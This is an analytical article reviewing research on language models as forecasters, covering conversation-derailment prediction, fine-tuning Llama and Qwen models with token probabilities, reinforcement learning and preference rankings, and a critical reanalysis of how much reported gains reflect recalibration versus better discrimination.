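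Sicilia and Alikhani also looked at how bias varied by topic. They used Llama 3.1 405B to sort the Reddit discussions into categories and corrected the results by hand. Mistral, Mixtral and Qwen2 under-predicted attacks most in discussions of ethics and morality, and least in those about politics and law or culture and identity. The researchers suggest that the subjects covered in preference training could explain this. Different base rates could explain it too. A model that almost never predicts an attack will under-predict attacks in each category by roughly the share of discussions that end in one, so its bias will be strongest where attacks are most common.

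A direct test would compare token-probability forecasts from a base model and its instruction-tuned version on the same discussions. It would also need questions about neutral outcomes, such as whether Wikipedia will delete an article, because instruction tuning can change a model's forecasts on any subject. If tuning lowered the average forecast from 50% to 35% for attacks but left it at 50% for deletions, that would suggest a bias specifically against predicting harm. A drop to 35% for both would suggest a general bias toward "no".

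Even that comparison would not isolate preference training, because instruction-tuned models also learn from example answers written by people or other models. A developer would have to provide versions of the model from just before and just after the preference stage. Researchers could then ask both versions whether a discussion will end in an attack and, separately, whether it will stay civil. If preference training specifically discourages predictions of harm, the later version should give a lower probability of an attack and a higher probability that the discussion stays civil.

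## Fine-tuning Llama to forecast how conversations end

Sicilia and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in two ways, training either the probability it assigns to the word "yes" or the percentage it writes. Training the probability of "yes" improved the forecasts by more than a shift in their overall level can explain, but training the written percentage hardly improved them.

The researchers split their eight collections into training and held-out sets in three ways and trained a separate model on each split, so each collection was held out from one model. They trained each model in five passes, each using 750 conversations per collection cut off at random points, for a total of about 19,000 to 23,000 unfinished conversations. A larger run used up to 5,000 conversations per collection, about four times as much data.

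### Training the probability of "yes"

The token-probability method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a base rate stated in each prompt. The penalty is −ln P(yes) if the event happened and −ln P(no) if it did not, where P is the probability the model assigns to that word. The researchers updated the weights after every batch of 12 conversations.

If the model cannot distinguish between a hundred conversations, 30 of which end in an attack, its average penalty is −0.3 ln P(yes) − 0.7 ln P(no), which is lowest when P(yes) is 30% and P(no) is 70%. The method therefore rewards probabilities that match how often attacks occur and leave nothing for any other word. Moving probability from other words to "yes" and "no" would by itself fix much of what was wrong with the untuned 70B model's token-probability forecasts, which scored 0.661 because "yes" got almost no probability. A fair test has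 to compare the tuned model with something better than those forecasts.

### Training the written percentage

For stated forecasts, the researchers used reinforcement learning with a logarithmic reward. The reward for a 70% forecast is ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not.

The trial answers come from a separate source, called a policy, which makes the training "off-policy". Let π(t) be the probability that the model writes answer t, q(t) the probability that the policy writes it, and R(t) the reward. The direction in which to change the weights is the gradient (∇) of the average reward:

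∇ Σ π(t)R(t) = Σ π(t) R(t) ∇ln π(t) = Σ q(t) × [π(t)/q(t)] × R(t) ∇ln π(t)

The first step uses the identity ∇π = π∇ln π. The second multiplies and divides by q(t), which turns the sum into an average over the policy's answers. The importance ratio, π(t)/q(t), corrects for the policy producing some answers more or less often than the model would. If the policy produces "40%" in 12% of cases and the model would produce it in 3%, the ratio is 0.03/0.12 = 0.25.

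Very large or small ratios make training unstable, so the researchers clipped them to between 0.5 and 1.5. The ratio of 0.25 becomes 0.5. They tried three policies:

- The explorer writes random percentages centred on the collection's base rate. At a base rate of 50%, about 96% of its answers lie between 30% and 70%.
- The exploiter writes the forecast of a model already tuned with the token-probability method.
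- The quantizer sorts each collection into ten clusters of conversations that look similar inside the model. It then writes the share of "yes" outcomes in the conversation's cluster.

The derivation works only if the policy can produce every answer the model might write. The exploiter and the quantizer have one answer per conversation, so their updates leave out the others and may not point in the direction that raises the average reward.

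### What the tuned models gained

In the next table, "corrected" forecasts had the true base rate in the prompt and Platt scaling fitted on about 250 conversations. "Uncorrected" forecasts had a deliberately wrong base rate in the prompt and no scaling. Untuned models had not trained on any of the collections, so the same corrected score is their baseline in both settings.

| Brier score | Familiar collections, corrected | Unfamiliar, corrected | Unfamiliar, uncorrected |
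|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untuned, stated | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.243 |
| Token-probability method | 0.210 | 0.224 | 0.239 |
| The same, four times the data | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.233 |
| Stated forecasts, explorer | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.242 |
| Stated forecasts, exploiter | 0.228 | 0.229 | 0.253 |
| Stated forecasts, quantizer | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.240 |
| The same, four times the data | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
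| Llama 2 70B, untuned, stated | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.236 |

The constant forecast has a Brier score of about 0.226. On familiar collections, the model tuned with the token-probability method beats it by 7%, or by 13% with more data, while the untuned 7B model does not beat it. Both models used the true base rate and were scaled separately, so the gain does not come from raising or lowering every forecast by the same amount. With more data, the tuned model also beats GPT-4, which scored 0.207 with the same adjustments.

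The comparison also switches from stated forecasts to forecasts taken from token probabilities, but this is unlikely to explain the gain, because the same switch made the untuned 70B model's scaled forecasts slightly worse. The gain over the untuned 7B model doesn't come from removing random variation either, because the researchers had that model write its most probable answer each time.

On unfamiliar collections, the gain after correction falls from 0.031 to 0.013 with the larger training set, and from 0.017 to 0.003 with the smaller one. More than half of the gain was therefore specific to the kinds of conversation the model had trained on. Sicilia and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. As a rough guide, if two sets of forecasts typically differ by 11 percentage points, chance can produce a gap of 0.003 in either direction over 4,000 conversations. The gain of 0.003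 is within that range, while the gain of 0.013 is well outside it.

Without correction, a better Brier score on unfamiliar collections could just mean that the forecasts were closer to the base rates on average. A constant forecast that missed every base rate by 13 percentage points would score about 0.243, like the untuned model, and one that missed by 8 points would score about 0.233, like the best tuned model. But most of the gap between the two models on these collections remains after scaling, which makes this explanation less likely.

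The average also hides a reversal. The researchers grouped the held-out collections by how much they resembled the training data, and compared each model with the untuned 70B:

| Improvement on Llama 2 70B, unfamiliar and uncorrected | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | −10.9% | −7.5% | +1.1% |
| Token-probability method, four times the data | +8.9% | +2.9% | −6.9% |
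| Stated forecasts, quantizer, four times the data | −10.7% | −3.7% | +4.5% |

The easy group contains Wikipedia attacks and item negotiations, which the models forecast after training on Reddit attacks and camping negotiations. The hard group contains court hearings, charity appeals and Reddit attacks, with no similar topic or outcome in the training data. The token-probability method made the 7B model worse on the hard group. According to the published abstract, tuning lets small models "compete with pre-trained models 10x their size". This is true on average but depends heavily on the small model's training data.

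Two other models did worse after token-probability tuning. On unfamiliar questions, before correction, Zephyr 7B's Brier score rose from 0.255 to 0.258 and the 1-billion-parameter model's rose from 0.244 to 0.252. After correction, the smaller model scored 0.228 with or without tuning, so its worse score came from the level or spread of its forecasts. Its average bias had changed from +6.5 to −5.5 percentage points. Zephyr's bias changed from +1.8 to −9.1 points, but its score was still 0.003 worse after correction.

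### Why the stated forecasts stayed close together

After tuning, Llama's token-probability forecasts had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 5 for its stated forecasts. For the three Wikipedia discussions at the start of this article, the tuned token-probability forecasts ranged from 27% to 72%, while the stated ones ranged only from 56% to 66%.

Such a narrow spread limits the possible gain. For well-calibrated forecasts, the Brier score equals that of the constant forecast minus the variance of the forecasts. A standard deviation of 5 points therefore lowers the score by 0.05² = 0.0025, and one of 11 points lowers it by 0.0121. Even perfectly calibrated stated forecasts with that spread would only reach a Brier score of about 0.224.

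After Platt scaling, the tuned models' stated forecasts scored 0.228 or 0.229, slightly worse than the constant forecast. They evidently contained little information about which conversations would end in "yes". If the forecasts had ranked conversations well despite their narrow range, scaling would have spread them out and improved the score.

Sicilia and colleagues suggest that the training objective did too little to stop the model's answers from collapsing into a narrow range. The quantizer may have added to the problem, because it averages outcomes over large clusters and those averages tend to be close to the base rate. Reinforcement learning made little difference. The uncorrected score was 0.240 with reinforcement learning and 0.241 when the researchers used ordinary supervised learning to train the model to copy the quantizer's answers.

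Forecasts near the middle of the probability range have an advantage on unfamiliar questions, where confident mistakes badly hurt the score. This may be why the stated forecasts did best on the hard group, in which case their success reflects caution more than an ability to generalise.

### Detectors that follow a conversation

A moderator needs a warning while the conversation is still going on. Tran and colleagues trained detectors, including one based on Llama 3.1 8B, that give a new forecast after every comment. If any forecast crosses the threshold, the detector counts as having predicted an attack, even if later forecasts fall.

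Tran and colleagues trained the models only on transcripts that stopped just before the final comment. They chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of conversations. For the six best models, each trained five times, 28 of the 30 chosen thresholds were above 50%, with an average of 65%. The researchers think the models overestimate the danger in heated moments that later pass, because the training data rarely included such moments.

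A high threshold can also make sense for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose the forecast is 55% now, and the next comment is equally likely to move it to 90% or 20%. An immediate alert will be right 55% of the time. A detector that waits, and raises an alert only if the forecast rises to 90%, will be right 85% of the time. But the attack may come in the next comment, before any alert.

The rule gives a detector no credit for revising its forecast. If only the last forecast counted, with the same thresholds, the fine-tuned Llama's accuracy would rise from 70.0% to 71.7% on Reddit and from 68.5% to 70.3% on Wikipedia.

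### Better detection or a different threshold?

Tran and colleagues report no Brier score or AUC, but the shares of caught attacks and false alarms are enough to estimate how well each detector separates conversations that end in an attack from civil ones. The last column below gives this estimate as the distance between the two groups' average risk scores, in standard deviations. It assumes normally distributed scores, as in the earlier comparison of Mixtral's prompts, and does not depend on the threshold. All accuracies are for equal numbers of attacks and civil conversations. The prompted Llama scored 58% on its Reddit discussions, but about 61% of those ended in an attack. With the same shares of caught attacks and false alarms, it would score 51.5% on a balanced set.

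| | Attacks caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wikipedia** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, yes/no prompt | 67% | 32% | 67.5% | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 75.6% | 38.7% | 68.5% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o, four examples in the prompt | 88.8% | 58% | 65.1% | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 83.8% | 55% | 64.5% | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B, with generated replies | 79.5% | 37% | 71.4% | 1.16 |
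| **Reddit** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, yes/no prompt | 82% | 79% | 51.5% | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 73.2% | 33.2% | 70.0% | 1.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 76.1% | 34.3% | 70.9% | 1.11 |
| Volunteers, second round | 55.6% | 15.6% | 70% | 1.15 |

On Reddit, fine-tuning made Llama much better at telling apart conversations that ended differently. Part of the improvement may come from a difference in testing, since the prompted model saw transcripts cut at random points, while the fine-tuned model read up to the last comment before the outcome. The prompted results also come from only 200 discussions per site, but sampling error is too small to explain the rise from 0.11 to 1.05. On Wikipedia, the prompted model was already almost as good as the fine-tuned model.

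Accuracy can be misleading. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o separated the two groups of conversations as well as the fine-tuned Llama did, but its accuracy was only 65.1% because it predicted attacks too often. With a threshold halfway between the two groups, a separation of 1.00 would give an accuracy of 69%, slightly above Llama's 68.5%.

Zhang and colleagues improved their own detector by fine-tuning Mistral 7B to write the next reply in a conversation. They generated five possible replies to each conversation, ran a trained classifier on each version and used the majority result as the forecast. Accuracy rose from 64.5% to 71.4%. Separation also rose, which moving a threshold could not have achieved. The test set has only about 840 conversations, so each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points.

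These detectors may rely mostly on how heated the latest comment is. When Tran and colleagues gave the fine-tuned Gemma only the latest comment instead of the whole conversation, its accuracy on Reddit fell only from 71.0% to 68.7%. They did not run this test on Llama.

### How people decide when to raise an alarm

Kim and colleagues argue that existing detectors fail to separate estimating how tense a conversation is from deciding whether to raise an alarm. They tested nine volunteers to see how people handle this decision, which provided the first human baseline for the task. Each volunteer read ten conversations per round and learned after each one whether they had been right.

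In the first round, the volunteers caught 22 of 45 attacks and raised false alarms in 11 of 45 civil conversations (24.4%). In the second, they raised 7 false alarms (15.6%). The fine-tuned Gemma had a false-alarm rate of 36.2% on the same conversations. The gap is probably real despite the small sample, because the 95% interval for the volunteers' second-round rate, about 8% to 29%, lies below Gemma's rate.

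The volunteers' separation of 1.15 is almost the same as Gemma's 1.11 on the full test set, though. If Gemma's threshold were high enough to cut its false alarms to 15.6%, the normal-distribution estimate is that it would catch about 54% of attacks, compared with the volunteers' 55.6%. Most of the volunteers' advantage in false alarms could therefore come from giving fewer warnings.

Kim and colleagues think the volunteers were more selective, not just more cautious. On average, Gemma's own forecast was 72% when it raised an alarm but only 61% when a volunteer did. Gemma's forecast fell after 61% of its own alarms, compared with 24% of the volunteers'. Some of that gap would arise even if the volunteers were no more selective, because Gemma raises an alarm when its forecast is unusually high, and unusually high values tend to fall afterwards. The volunteers never saw the forecast, so it did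 not trigger their alarms.

Better evidence comes from the system that waits when simulated replies suggest that a quarrel will calm down. It cut false alarms to 26.7% without losing accuracy. When the researchers made the detector wait equally often but at random moments, false alarms fell only to 30.2% and accuracy dropped from 70.9% to 69.4%, so choosing when to wait helped.

False alarms matter more on a live forum than in these balanced tests. If 5% of discussions ended in an attack and the fine-tuned Llama kept its detection and false-alarm rates from Reddit, only about one in ten of its warnings would be correct. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of users named false alarms as a common problem with such tools. Imran and colleagues propose alerting a human moderator when the forecast is above 70% and sending an automated reminder to stay civil when it is between 30% and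 70%. These thresholds come from a dataset in which 43% of threads turned toxic, so a forum with fewer toxic threads would need to set its own.

### Forecasting what people believe

Some forecasts concern a person's state of mind rather than an event. Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, asked models how certain a speaker was of being satisfied with a deal, liking a conversation partner or being happy with a booking service. Speakers had rated the deals and conversation partners themselves, while observers had rated speakers' happiness with the booking service. The researchers converted each rating into a probability based on how many other ratings were lower.

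They tested Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, among other models, but did not fine-tune it. Instead, they trained small prediction models on the internal features of M2-BERT, a separate model designed to represent long texts. They compared these with the language models' written answers, with and without a linear correction:

| Improvement in squared error on a constant forecast | 100 training examples | 800 training examples |
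|---|---|---|
| Written answers, uncorrected | −370% | |
| Written answers, linear correction | +1.5% | +2.1% |
| Trained linear model | −1.0% | +0.1% |
| Trained neural network | | −9.2% |
| Trained random forest | | +1.3% |

The raw answers had 4.7 times the squared error of the constant forecast, but a correction with two fitted numbers brought their error slightly below it. Their correlation with the true values was only 0.14, so a linear correction could explain at most about 0.14² = 2% of the variation. The correction achieved most of that with 100 examples, and the trained models did no better with eight times as many.

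Averaging ten answers also raised the smaller Llama's improvement over the constant forecast from 0.6% to 2.1%, more than the 1.5% the larger Llama achieved with a single answer.

In another test relevant to uncertainty-aware prompting, Sicilia and Alikhani asked both Llama models whether two people negotiating over camping supplies would both be satisfied. The models answered either yes or no, or on a scale from 1 to 10, where anything above 5 counted as "yes". With the scale, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 65.5% and its F1 from 0.717 to 0.778. The 70B model's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 70.5%.

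These figures imply that the 8B model predicted satisfaction about 16 percentage points more often with the scale, and the 70B model about 8 points more often. They also imply that at least 68% of the pairs were satisfied, so always answering "yes" would have been more accurate than the 8B model with either prompt. If the true share was 70%, the scale raised the share of satisfied pairs that the 8B model identified from 71% to 86%, but it also raised the share of other pairs that the model wrongly called satisfied from 65% to 83%. The model was no better at telling the pairs apart, and its accuracy improved because it answered "yes" more often and most pairs were satisfied.

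## Fine-tuning on resolved questions about world events

Reinforcement learning barely improved the percentages Llama 2 wrote when forecasting conversations. It has worked better with newer models that write all of their own trial forecasts during training, on questions about elections, economic data and company announcements. Only one of the studies below trained a Llama model on such questions. The others used Qwen models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

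### How a model learns from outcomes

The researchers need questions that they can already answer but the model cannot. They choose events from after the model's training data ends and give it only news from before a cutoff date. Each training step then works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its own reasoning and a final probability.
2. A program scores each probability against the actual outcome. It uses a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper.
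3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This applies to the reasoning as well as the final number.

The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and DeepSeek first used it for mathematics. Suppose the model gives forecasts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score:

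| Forecast | Advantage if "yes" | Advantage if "no" | Average if the true probability is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.08 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

On a single question, the most extreme forecast on the correct side always earns the largest reward. Forecasts near 30% earn the largest reward only on average, over many similar questions. Xu and colleagues add that a reward based on one outcome can teach a model to write reasoning that rationalises that outcome.

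Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise matters by training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one version of the model for giving the correct answer. For another, Levy treated the correct answer as a percentage, drew "yes" or "no" at random with that probability, and rewarded the model according to the draw. In one run, the second version did nearly as well as the first. In another run, with different random draws, its performance was closer to that of a model rewarded only for using the right format.

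Levy then trained on Polymarket prices instead of outcomes. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that prices are the better target for rare kinds of event and outcomes for common ones. The arithmetic supports this. If the true probability is 30%, a single outcome has a mean squared distance of 0.21 from it, while a price that is ten points off has a squared distance of only 0.01. The average of about 21 similar outcomes would be as precise as that price. After training on prices, Levy's small model agreed with the market more closely than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This does not show that it predicted events better, and it could have come closer to the market partly by learning how high prices usually are.

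### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This keeps updates similar in size across questions, but in forecasting it changes which answers training reinforces.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and half the model's answers are 70% and half are 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecasts score 0.04 better than the group average. If it doesn't, they score 0.16 worse. Their average advantage is:

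0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02

Training correctly discourages them. But the standard deviation of the scores is 0.04 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, so after division the advantage is +1 or −1:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

Training now favours the overconfident forecast, because the division has removed the information that a confident mistake loses four times as much as a confident success gains.

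Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive the general case. With a large group, the average divided advantage of a forecast is approximately:

p × (r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀

Here p is the true probability, r₁ is the forecast's score if the event happens, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores in that case. r₀, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if the event does not happen. As forecasts cluster above 50%, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, which shrinks the penalty for being wrong. Forecasts then rise further, and the difference between σ₀ and σ₁ grows. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the average is proportional to the true advantage.

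The first test used artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers. With division, the model ended up predicting 99% for every category with a rate above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Accuracy was 75% with or without division, but calibration error was 0.239 with it and 0.002 without. Division also lowered AUC from 0.82 to 0.75, because the model no longer distinguished a category with a 60% rate from one with a 90% rate.

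They found the same problem when they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments. Calibration error was 0.292 with division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 67% with division and 68% without it, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

The same pattern appears in forecasts of world events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason on answers from its larger R1 model. With division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without division, the share was 7.9%, but some answers became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. They then added penalties for such text and trained on about ten times as many questions, after which 13.1%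 of the forecasts were in those ranges.

They also used each question only once, because the model starts to memorise outcomes on a second pass. Lee and colleagues similarly recommend stopping training early to keep forecasts away from 0% and 100%.

### Llama on open-ended questions

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 3 4B, as well as their main model, OpenForecaster, a version of Qwen3-8B. Most of their training questions are open-ended, such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister in July 2025. The model gives a short answer and estimates the probability that it is correct.

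DeepSeek-V3 wrote the questions from about 248,000 news articles. Llama 4 Maverick checked them and removed hints, leaving 52,183 questions. The checks were necessary because more than 40% of the questions selected at an intermediate stage contained their own answer, and training on such questions made Qwen worse at forecasting.

Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, gaining 25 percentage points in accuracy on 302 test questions from May to August 2025. This put it ahead of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters that had not been fine-tuned. The other two small models also improved, and Llama kept improving with more training data.

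A level shift in the probabilities cannot explain the rise in accuracy, because it would leave the answers unchanged. Still, better foresight may not account for all of the rise. Chandak and colleagues attribute the size of the gain partly to Llama's poor starting point. Unlike Qwen3, Llama had no earlier reinforcement learning, so it may also have learned to use the supplied news articles and to commit to an answer in the required form.

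The probabilities need a separate check. A correct answer with confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scores −q², so here a higher score is better. If a model is right in a share a of cases and always states the same confidence q, its average score is:

a(2q − q²) − (1 − a)q² = 2aq − q²

This is highest when q equals a, which gives a score of a². It plays the same role as the constant forecast on yes/no questions.

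In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open-ended questions and tested it on 207 others:

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.3% | −0.009 | 0.037 |
| After training | 22.4% | 0.086 | 0.050 |

Stating 19.3% every time would have raised Qwen's score before training by 0.046, almost half of the total gain of 0.095. The additional correct answers account for another 0.013. The remaining 0.036 required Qwen to state higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which it may already have been able to do to some extent before training.

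The reward affected whether the models tried to answer. When the Brier-type score was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A guess with a 5% chance of being right can earn at most 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, barely more than the zero earned by answering "Unknown". Chandak and colleagues added one point for each correct answer, which raises that maximum to 0.0525 without changing the stated confidence that earns it. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

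### Did the yes/no questions only correct the level?

Training Qwen on 20,000 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Manifold improved its forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, another forecasting site. Training on a mixture of 10,000 yes/no and 10,000 open-ended questions also improved them, but training on open-ended questions alone did not.

For the final model, the researchers therefore added 2,000 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus to the 52,000 open-ended ones, and they describe this addition as essential. They kept the two kinds in separate batches. In a random mixture, each batch of 256 would have contained fewer than ten yes/no questions. However, their evidence that the addition is essential comes from the larger Manifold sets, and they do not report results for the final model without the Metaculus questions.

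A level shift is a plausible explanation for the benefit. On an open-ended question, the model gives the probability that its own answer is right, while on a yes/no question it gives the probability of an event that someone else chose. Open-ended training therefore provides no information about how often yes/no questions resolve "yes". The 2,000 Metaculus questions fill only about eight batches on each pass through the data. That may be enough for the model to learn a typical answer, but it is little training in what makes particular events likely.

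OpenForecaster's answers to reversed questions also fit this explanation. If the model had learned that yes/no questions usually resolve "no", it would give both an event and its opposite too low a probability. After training, one measure of how far the two probabilities are from totalling 100% rose from 0.043 to 0.063, even though answers to differently worded versions of the same question became more consistent. Other errors could also cause this rise, and the published measure does not show whether the totals were above or below 100%.

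Chandak and colleagues report accuracy and Brier scores for the Metaculus questions, but not the base rate, the average forecast or AUC. They treat 50% as the accuracy of a naive forecaster, but if only 19% of questions resolved "yes", as in one Metaculus tournament, always answering "no" would be right 81% of the time. Without AUC to compare models trained with and without yes/no questions, we cannot tell whether those questions improved discrimination.

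### What training changed in gpt-oss-120b

In their study of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 news questions, with eight trial forecasts per question and no division by the standard deviation. They tried five proper scoring rules as rewards, including the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores. The other two were Beta(2,8), which puts extra weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8), which puts extra weight on errors near 50%.

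The 965 test questions had a base rate of 28.5%, so the constant forecast scores 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.204.

| Reward | Brier score | Skill score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.186 | 9% | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 19% | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 19% | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 18% | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 18% | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 15% | 0.095 | 0.737 |

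The untrained model already beat the constant forecast. Training it on the Brier score lowered that score by another 0.021 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.031). Calibration error also fell by almost half, so part of the gain came from adjusting the probabilities.

Perfect recalibration would have lowered the untrained model's Brier score by at least 0.012, or 57% of the gain from training. This minimum follows from the model's published ECE of 0.110. ECE averages the sizes of the gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, and the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score averages their squares. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so reliability is at least 0.110² = 0.012.

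Most of this error probably came from forecasts that were too high or too low on average. The average forecast cannot differ from the base rate by more than the ECE, here 11 percentage points, and a difference of that size would add 0.012 to the Brier score. Under the statistical model of bias, information and noise, less bias accounts for a 5.75% reduction in the Brier score, or about 0.011. The closeness of the two figures suggests that most of the untrained model's forecasts were wrong in the same direction. They were probably too high, because the trained versions gave low probabilities much more often.

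The overall level of the forecasts the model learned to make also suited the test, because the base rate was 27.0% in the training questions and 28.5% in the test questions. If half the test questions had resolved "yes", lowering every forecast could have made the score worse.

Training seems to have improved discrimination too, but by less than the table suggests. Over the three repeats of the Brier training, AUC averaged 0.740, a gain of 0.015 over the untrained model, compared with 0.026 in the table. All six repeated runs, three with each of the two main rewards, had a higher AUC than the untrained model. But they all used the same 965 questions, and a single AUC on a set of this size has a standard error of about 0.02. The standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions is smaller, but the study doesn't report it.

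Less noise could also raise AUC. Taking the median of five answers from the untrained model raised its AUC to 0.742, about as much as training did on average. Less noise doesn't explain the whole effect of training, though, because taking the median of the Brier-trained model's answers also raised its AUC, to 0.771.

The estimated gain in information is evidence of a real improvement. For the Brier-trained model, the gain was 3.7% to 4.1% of the untrained model's score, whether the researchers used one answer, the median of five or all five separately. For the model trained on the logarithmic score, it was only 0.8% to 1.3%.

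Beta(8,8) is an exception. It improved the Brier score by 0.013 while barely reducing calibration error, and in the statistical model, almost as much of this gain comes from information as from bias. But this was a single training run, and the trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's, so it is hard to credit the scoring rule alone for the gain.

### How much recalibration could explain elsewhere

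The same calculation works for other studies that report a Brier score and ECE. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 news questions using the logarithmic score, then tested it on 500 more news questions and 293 Metaculus questions. The table also includes the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from the 2025 outcome-training study, in the version trained without division on the larger training set.

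| Model and test questions | Brier before | Brier after | ECE before | Minimum reduction from recalibration | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, news | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.110 | 0.012 | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.047 | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, news | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.030 | 66% |
| Qwen 14B, Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.192 | 0.089 | 0.008 | 34% |

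Sampling error makes the measured ECE somewhat too high, especially on small sets. For the 293 Metaculus questions, this could inflate the minimum by about 0.006, but the corrected minimum would still be around 60% of the gain. Perfect recalibration is also slightly better than anything a user could achieve, because it requires knowing the outcomes of the test questions.

These shares are minimums, so the low figure for Polymarket doesn't show that the rest of that gain came from better discrimination. Neither study of the Qwen models reports AUC or a base rate.

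The calculation also weakens a comparison between models of different sizes. On Metaculus, the trained Qwen3-32B scored 0.179 and an untrained Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters scored 0.211. The larger model's ECE was 0.191, so perfect recalibration would lower its score to 0.175 or less. The smaller model's lead may therefore reflect better calibration more than better knowledge of the events.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be on a related task, in which AI agents estimate whether they will succeed at a task while working on it. Before training, their average confidence was 47.5%, but they succeeded only 5.7% of the time. Training lowered average confidence to between 8% and 16%, depending on the version. Narrowing the gap between average confidence and the success rate lowered the Brier score by at least 0.16 on its own. The paper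 attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning the base rate, and relies on AUC as evidence of better discrimination.

### A control with random rankings

Training on forecasts could also help for reasons unrelated to outcomes, such as extra practice with news summaries. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) includes a control model meant to rule this out.

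In one study, researchers had two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, write two different forecasts for each of 9,427 Polymarket questions. They ranked the forecast closer to the outcome above the other. They then trained the models on these rankings with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The control models went through the same process with randomised rankings.

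| Brier score on 2,300 questions | Untrained | Control | Trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

The control, trained on pairs of forecasts ranked by coin flip, improved little, so the other models must have learned something from the outcomes. They could have learned the base rate. If 35% of the training questions resolve "yes", the lower forecast is closer to the outcome in 65% of pairs, and training teaches the model to give lower forecasts in general. In the control's random rankings, the lower forecast is preferred only half the time, so the control learns nothing about the base rate.

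A stronger control would shuffle the real outcomes among the questions. The lower forecast would still rank first in 65% of pairs, so the control model would learn the right overall level for its forecasts without learning which questions should get higher ones. Turtel and colleagues describe their control as having random rankings in one passage and random outcomes in another, and they don't say whether the randomisation preserved the share of "yes" outcomes.

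Ranking also creates the same incentive as dividing by the standard deviation. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 90% is closer to the outcome than a forecast of 70% in seven pairs out of ten, so training favours it, however badly it does in the other three. The researchers note that the Brier score penalises large errors more heavily, but their ranking ignores the size of errors.

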